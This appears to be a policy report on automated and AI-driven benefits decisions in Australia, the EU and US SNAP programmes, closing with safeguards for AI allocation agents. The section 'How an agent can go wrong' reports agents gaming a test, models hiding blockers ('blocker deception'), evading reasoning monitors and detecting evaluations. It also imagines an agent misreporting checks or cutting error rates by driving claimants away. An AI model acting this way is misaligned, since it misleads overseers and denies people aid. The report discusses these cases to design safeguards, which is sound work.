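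Hearing only about the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but it also raised the average for perceived loss of control from 4.14 to about 4.5. When the description added that decisions were hard to contest, perceived loss of control rose to 5.36 and trust fell below its level in the human version.

The experiment measured attitudes to imagined systems. The two other risks it described, dependence on AI and a lack of transparency, had almost the same effect, so participants may have been reacting to bad news in general. No version described human officials whose decisions were hard to challenge, so the results cannot show whether people would mind that less. The results do suggest that a government cannot rely on efficiency alone to keep public support.

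### When human review is only nominal

Governments often answer these concerns by promising that a person will review the decision. In Michigan, that person applied the same rules as the software. Australia has two more recent examples.

A 2022 law change gave officials discretion over whether to cancel job seekers' payments, but for more than two years the software kept cancelling them with no step for officials to exercise it (iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*). The cancellations affected 1,009 people. Even after the head of the responsible department ordered a pause, the system cancelled another 45 people's benefits, as Information Age reports.

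In aged care, assessors meet the person and enter their answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool, which ANAO's *Aged care single assessment system* describes as a rules-based algorithm that sorts older people into funding levels. In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Assessors had no legal power to replace its result, even if they thought it was clinically inappropriate. The Ombudsman did not test how often the results were wrong, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

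Reviewers who can overrule an automated decision may still rarely do so. From 2014 to 2019, Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result, but AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, reported that they did so in fewer than one in 100 cases, partly because they lacked time and feared their managers' reaction. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the checking the policies expect.

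People do not always defer to computers. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them more careful. Idaho's reviewers also raised most of the care budgets they reconsidered.

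Whether human reviewers can correct an automated decision seems to depend mostly on their working conditions. They need evidence the software did not use, enough time to read it, and authority to change the result without having to give more justification than they would for agreeing with it. An agency can test its review process by adding cases it knows were decided wrongly. If reviewers catch only five out of 50, the review is a formality.

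### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The article makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. The last exception covers many benefits decisions, and it requires the authorising law to include suitable safeguards.

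Under official EU guidance, a decision still counts as based "solely" on automated processing if an employee's approval is only a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender who receives it "draws strongly" on it. A benefits agency that relies heavily on a risk score could face the same argument, even if an official signs the decision letter.

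The court considered explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), after a phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of her credit score. It ruled that she was entitled to an understandable account of how the system had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. This is close to Stewart's proposal, except that the company would choose which changes to show her. If a trade secret is involved, the company must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she can see.

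The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, cut, stop or reclaim them. Developers must design these systems so that people can override them. Public authorities must assign trained staff to oversee them, assess their effect on fundamental rights and tell affected people about their use. A person can also ask what part the system played in a decision. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a postponement the European Commission proposed in November 2025 moves the start to 2 December 2027.

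The EU AI Act does not generally cover software that only follows rules written entirely by people, so it probably would not have covered Robodebt or Michigan's MiDAS. But Article 22 of the GDPR applies to any automated processing of personal data, including dividing a yearly income by 26, as Robodebt did.

### Australia's unfinished framework

The Royal Commission recommended in 2023 that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. More than three years later, the country still did not have one. Carolino reported in July 2026 that the government was considering such a framework as part of its approach to AI safety (*Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care*). In September Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill that would make agencies assess risks and explain automated decisions to the people affected, and would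 generally stop them from automating discretionary judgments (OPAX, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, 2026). A bill from an independent is unlikely to pass without government support.

In the aged-care investigation, the Ombudsman found that the health department had not complied with the Commission's recommendations on review, plain explanations, access to algorithms and an auditing body. The department published information about its classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, 20 days before the Ombudsman's report, but it was unclear whether outside experts could use that information to reproduce a result. The Ombudsman wanted a law that would let officials substitute their own decision. The department only noted this and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases. A review route for exceptional circumstances should open in January 2027.

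A person who wins a dispute may still be worse off than before the decision. In March 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found agencies "unfair and unreasonable" in how they handled claims for financial loss caused by their own mistakes (*Government agencies unfair and unreasonable in administering financial remedies* (2026)).

### Disability plans that reviewers may be unable to change

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support such as carers, therapy and equipment. Under the system the government plans to replace, officials decide which supports a person needs, and a tribunal can reconsider each support. Under the new system, an assessor would record the person's needs, and a fixed method would turn the assessment into a total budget. Lyons (2025), in *NDIS plans will be computer-generated, with human involvement dramatically cut*, reported from an internal briefing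 that a computer program would generate the plans and staff would have no discretion to change them.

Accounts differ on what the tribunal could then do. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing says in *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning (from mid-2026)* (2026) that the tribunal's role does not change and it keeps the same powers as the original decision-maker. But agency executives confirmed to a Senate committee that the tribunal could no longer alter a person's plan or reinstate funding (Lyons, 2025, *Most NDIS participants will lose external avenue to appeal funding amounts*). People with Disability Australia's *Disability representative organisations call for transparency on ‘Computer-Generated NDIS Plans’* adds that the tribunal could only trigger a reassessment by the original decision-maker.

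Both accounts could be accurate. Giving a tribunal the same powers as an official achieves little if the official cannot change the budget. The department says reviewers will check whether the assessment captured the person's needs and whether the official applied the budget rules correctly. They can also examine how the person may spend the money.

Suppose Ana's assessment is accurate and the official follows every rule, but the method sets her budget at A$40,000 when the support she needs costs A$60,000. A reviewer would find no mistake to correct. This could happen to anyone whose needs are unusual among people who gave similar assessment answers, as it did under Idaho's formula. Another assessment could also lower Ana's budget, which gives her a reason not to appeal.

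The department has a reasonable case for a standard method. It says the current approach produces inconsistent decisions, more disputes and long delays. Adding supports on appeal also favours people who have the energy and help to appeal. But a standard method can still allow exceptions. Reviewers could be allowed to depart from the budget when the evidence shows it does not meet the person's needs, and the agency could use those cases to find faults in its method.

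The government had planned to start moving people to the new system in mid-2026. In September it was still only planning to use the algorithm, which nobody had yet validated, according to Weisenberger (2026), in *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?*

A separate law passed in August 2026 has already changed how people request a new plan. If their needs change significantly before the scheduled reassessment, the agency now has 90 days just to decide whether to reassess them, although they can still request urgent changes separately. The law will also require participants to keep spending records for three years, and those who cannot show that they used the money correctly may have to repay it (NDIS (2026)). This puts the burden of proof on participants, as Robodebt did, but they will know in advance which records to keep and for how long.

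## What must be added when an AI agent allocates benefits?

Robodebt's software followed the same few steps for every file, so anyone who had seen its rules could have predicted what it would do to Tom. An allocation agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out its own steps in deciding or administering benefits. To handle Mara's heating grant, it might read her payslips, email her old employer, search a tax database, and then approve her claim or send her a bill. It might take quite different steps for her neighbour. An agent still needs a sound objective and a working appeals process, but nobody can check its steps before it chooses them, so it also needs limits on what it can do.

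### What agencies use in late 2026

Several American states are buying tools that look for mistakes in SNAP food assistance cases. Most of the details below come from Blake, who relays an investigation by Proof News. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) is the source for the New Hampshire project.

| State | Tool | Status | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
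| Michigan | AI and fixed rules that check SNAP cases before approval | In use | 17,500 reviews in three months; $150,000 in potential errors |
| Nevada | Risk scores for SNAP cases | In use | $130,000 a month in overpayments during the first two months |
| West Virginia | The same product as Nevada | Due to be fully operational by early 2027 | None yet |
| Florida | Machine learning to find SNAP errors | Lawmakers have approved $4 million | None yet |
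| New Hampshire | Google's Gemini, to help people start unemployment claims | In development | None yet |

Michigan's tool is the most likely of the SNAP systems to use a language model. It runs on Google Vertex AI, according to States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), but that platform also hosts other kinds of machine learning. The state says its staff make every eligibility decision. It has not disclosed how often the tool flags a correct case. The potential errors amount to less than $9 per review.

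David Knezek, a senior official, told Michigan legislators that the tool could target the cases most likely to contain payment errors and those "most likely for fraud". Payment errors and fraud are different, as the state's experience with MiDAS showed. ACLU of Michigan's *AI SNAP Benefits FOIA* (2026), a letter to the state, questions whether the tool will judge applications accurately and fairly. According to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026), the group has also raised the issue of federal approval and warned that the state has an incentive to deny benefits in error.

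Nevada says its system has not led to wrongful denials or delays. The overpayment figure comes from SAS, which sells the system, and does not cover underpayments. Nevada's error rate was already well below the national average, so another state might get different results. In Florida, members of Congress questioned the plan in August 2026 (WLRN's *Democratic lawmakers raise questions over state plans to use AI* (2026)). Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes states as spending millions on "untested AI systems".

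None of these accounts describes an agent that decides claims by itself. *Policy & Practice* (2026), the American Public Human Services Association's magazine for people who run benefits programmes, lists an article that promotes "agentic AI". This shows interest in agents rather than use of them, though some agencies may be using them without having said so publicly.

### Could AI reduce payment errors?

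Chohlas-Wood simulated how much AI could help, using federal audit records from 2022 to 2024, which list each payment error and its cause. The simulation assumed that AI would flag some of those errors for staff to check before payment, but no language model read any case files.

It compared this with a risk score, which shows staff which cases to search but not what to look for. It also tested a combination, in which staff check the AI's flags in order of risk, then search the cases without flags.

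| Assumption | Risk score | AI flags |
|---|---|---|
| What staff check | A whole category, such as earned income | One possible mistake |
| Time per check | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Chance that a check corrects an error that is there | 50% | 80% |

The simulation also assumed that AI would flag 80 per cent of the errors visible in a file, and that one flag in five would be false.

Of the 48 contiguous states and the District of Columbia, 27 started with an error rate of at least 6 per cent, the level at which a state must start sharing benefit costs. The combination brought 26 of them below 6 per cent, compared with 25 for the risk score and 19 for AI flags. Where both the risk score and the combination brought the rate below 6 per cent, reviews based on the risk score typically cost about seven times as much as those based on the combination.

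Much of that advantage comes from the assumptions. Four in five flags are real and staff correct 80 per cent of those, so they correct one error for about every eight minutes of work. If one in five of the categories they search under the risk score contains an error, they would correct only one error in every ten searches, which would take 100 minutes.

Ordinary searches may take less time than the 20 minutes per case that the simulation allowed. In one state, experienced staff checked both earned and unearned income in under five minutes per case. Cutting the simulated time to five minutes for each category reduced the cost advantage to 3.5 times. The combination remained cheaper in most places under every alternative Chohlas-Wood tried.

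AI cannot flag a job that the applicant never mentioned if nothing in the file points to it. A state with a 10 per cent error rate must eliminate 40 per cent of its errors by value to reach 6 per cent. AI flags 80 per cent of the errors visible in the file and staff correct 80 per cent of those, so flags alone fix 64 per cent of visible errors. The state can therefore reach 6 per cent with flags alone only if at least 62.5 per cent of its errors by value are visible. In the simulation, California got below 6 per cent with flags alone, but Massachusetts did not.

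The audit data leave out households found to be completely ineligible, as *Reducing SNAP Error Rates* (2026), an analysis of the same kind of data, also notes. This made most states' starting error rates a few points too low and the target easier to reach. The simulation also did not measure delays, requests for documents or wrongful denials, so a real tool could match all of its results while making eligible people wait longer for food assistance.

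### Checking an agency's reasons against the law

Software can also check the reason an agency gives for a decision. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) presents a system that does this for CalFresh, California's version of SNAP. A language model translates the state's eligibility rules into logical statements, each linked to its source, and then translates the agency's reason in the same way. A solver, a program that tests whether a set of statements can all be true, looks for contradictions and lists the rules involved.

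In one case, San Diego County stopped a man's benefits because his income was too high. The solver compared his monthly income of $2,678.41 with a limit of $2,082 and found no contradiction. When the researchers changed the decision to "eligible" but kept the reason, the solver found a contradiction and identified the relevant rule.

In a test on 50 hearing decisions, the system's reported accuracy was 0.977. But the test created mistakes by reversing decisions, which makes them unusually obvious, since an agency is unlikely to approve someone because their income is too high. The system was worse at identifying the right rules, scoring between 0.51 and 0.83 out of 1 depending on the subject.

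Wrongful refusals can be harder to catch. Refusing someone with a low income does not contradict the rule that people with high incomes are ineligible. To find the mistake, the system must also check the income the agency gives for that person, which it can do only if the file is correct. For example, Robodebt could have reduced Tom's benefit on the grounds that he earned A$500 a fortnight, which would have been a valid reason if true. Without his payslips, the solver could not have detected that the figure was wrong.

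### How an agent can go wrong

An agent may improve its score in a way nobody anticipated. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that California has since sued OpenAI over its safeguards. A benefits agent would have a very different job, but it might also find it easier to change the records used to judge it than to do the work.

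An agent could also repeat one misreading across thousands of cases. The man in San Diego earned $336 every two weeks, which the county converted to $728.11 a month. If an agent mistook the $336 for weekly pay, it would calculate about $1,455 a month, and that error alone would put him above $1,354, the standard income limit for one person at the time. A caseworker might make this mistake once, but copies of the same model could make it with every payslip that has a similar layout, and a second copy used to check the first might well make it too.

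Software with fixed rules also repeats mistakes, but programmers can usually identify every affected case once they find the faulty rule. An AI agent may misread only certain documents, for reasons nobody can trace to a line of code.

An agent may also fail to mention that something went wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that its November 2026 models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced it.

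These tests did not involve benefits, but the same behaviour could do serious harm in a benefits system. Suppose an agent cannot open Mara's payslip, so it estimates her income from a yearly total and reports that it has checked her earnings. An official reading the report would have no reason to look for the payslip.

### What an agent could do for claimants

Robodebt saved staff time because the department no longer asked employers for pay details. An AI agent could make those requests with little staff time, read the replies in whatever format they arrive, and follow up when an employer does not answer. With such an agent, the department could have carried the burden of proof without hiring thousands of people.

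Cheaper evidence would not help everyone if the office were still judged by money recovered. If an agent cut the cost of obtaining payslips from 50 to 2 in the earlier example, the office would gain by checking Olga's, because they would secure a real debt. It would still lose by checking Mara's, because they would clear her of a false debt. To help people like Mara, the office would have to obtain payslips for everyone, not only for people it expected to owe money.

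An agent could also work for the claimant. Some states are introducing chatbots that answer questions about Medicaid eligibility. A more capable agent could have compared Tom's debt notice with his bank records, noticed wages listed for months when he had no job, and drafted his appeal. Very few of Robodebt's false debts reached the tribunal, so help with appeals could have made a large difference. With many more appeals, the tribunal would have needed a way to apply one ruling to similar cases, or it might have ended up with a queue like the one at Missouri's call centres.

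### An instruction to reduce errors

Suppose a state tells an agent to bring its SNAP payment error rate below 6 per cent. The agent could do this in several ways:

| Action | Why the error rate falls |
|---|---|
| Correct a wage that someone typed wrongly | The payment is now right |
| Get missing pay records from an employer | The payment is now right |
| Demand a year of payslips from people with irregular earnings | Some people who are hard to pay accurately drop out |
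| Close a case if the person does not reply within ten days | Wrongful closures do not count as payment errors |
| Refuse anyone whose records disagree | Wrongful refusals do not count either |
| Add $50 to correct payments | The error is too small to count, and total spending rises |
| Correct only the files that auditors will check | The auditors find fewer errors |

Suppose the state pays $80 million to people with steady earnings, with $4 million in errors, and $20 million to people with irregular earnings, with $5 million in errors. Its error rate is 9 per cent. Half the errors are overpayments and half are underpayments, so correcting them does not change total spending.

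If the agent corrects $3.1 million of the errors, the rate falls to 5.9 per cent. If it instead drives away 80 per cent of the people with irregular earnings, total spending falls to $84 million and errors fall to $5 million. The rate is then just under 6 per cent, which meets the target, but eligible people lose $16 million in food assistance. CBPP's *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* makes the general point that a programme can be technically accurate and still fail to reach people who need it.

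A better instruction would be:

> Pay every household the amount the law entitles it to, on time. Count money lost through a wrongful refusal, closure or delay as an error. Ask a household only for information that is missing and could change its benefit, and try to get it from an employer or another agency first. If information is still missing or records disagree, explain the problem to a caseworker. Do not refuse or reduce the benefit or close the case yourself. Handle every case the same way, whether or not an auditor may check it. Report the payment error rate, but do not treat it as a target.

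This permits the first two actions in the table and excludes the others. The agent could not demand a year of payslips when one month would be enough, or close a case because nobody replied. It also could not add $50 to a correct payment or give special treatment to files that auditors will check. If the state counted the $16 million in lost assistance as an error, driving people away would produce an error rate of 25 per cent.

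The instruction would not solve every problem. A household cannot stay on SNAP forever without renewing its benefits, so a caseworker would eventually have to close some cases after trying to reach the household. The agent could also refer more cases than staff could handle. Nobody has tested this instruction, and an agent might not follow it, so the state should also restrict what the agent can do.

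### Limits on the agent

The earlier failures and the recent tests suggest seven further requirements. Only the last is already routine in a large benefits programme.

| Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Limited authority | Inferred from Robodebt |
| Referral when facts are missing | Partly tested in coding, not in benefits |
| Approval before steps that are hard to reverse | Inferred from Michigan and the Netherlands |
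| Limits on batch size | Inferred from Robodebt |
| Automatic halts | Inferred from Robodebt and later Australian failures |
| Complete case records | Inferred from Robodebt and Michigan |
| Audits of people who did not appeal | Already used in SNAP |

An agent's authority should be narrower than its technical access. It may need to read payment records, for example, without being allowed to create a debt. Blycha and colleagues propose registering each agent to a legally responsible person or organisation, checking its authority every time it acts, and making that authority revocable at any point. They list testing the approach as an open question. A simpler precaution is to let the agent read files and draft letters but give it no means of changing a benefit.

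Before using an agent, an agency can test whether it refers incomplete cases. The agency could remove the payslips from 100 old files and count how often the agent reports that they are missing. If the agent reports this for only 90 files, it may be deciding one in ten incomplete cases without the evidence it needs.

A person should approve any step that could leave someone without money, such as stopping a payment or taking a tax refund. Approving a small benefit usually needs less caution, although a sudden change of bank account may be a sign of identity theft. Human approval takes time. If ten officials had to approve the 20,000 notices a week sent under Robodebt, each would have about one minute per notice.

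The agency could limit the agent to 1,000 decisions at a time and check 50 at random before letting it continue. If a misreading affected 5 per cent of the decisions, the check would have a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If it affected only 1 per cent, the chance would be 39 per cent. The agency should also check cases with unusual documents, where a rare misreading is more likely.

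Software outside the agent's control should stop it when checks find too many wrong decisions. Amanda Renteria of Code for America told Axios that states should try AI in small counties first and watch for sharp drops in eligibility. But a drop can have other causes. *167K Michiganders fell off SNAP since last summer* (Rahman, 2026) reports that Michigan lost 167,000 SNAP recipients amid new work requirements and paperwork, and AP (2026) links the national decline to work rules, stricter checks and backlogs. Comparing counties that use the agent with similar counties that don't would make its effect easier to see.

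The agency also needs a record of the documents the agent opened, the searches that failed and the model version it used. Other software should create this record, since the agent's own account may leave out an obstacle. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It also showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated, so good results in a test may not carry over to real claims.

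Audits of real decisions should include people who never complained. States already review a random sample of households whose SNAP benefits they denied, suspended or ended, and federal staff recheck some of those reviews (USDA Food and Nutrition Service). Michigan's review of its unappealed fraud findings shows how much such an audit can uncover. When an agent handles cases, the sample should also include people who gave up after repeated requests for documents, even if the agency never formally denied them benefits.
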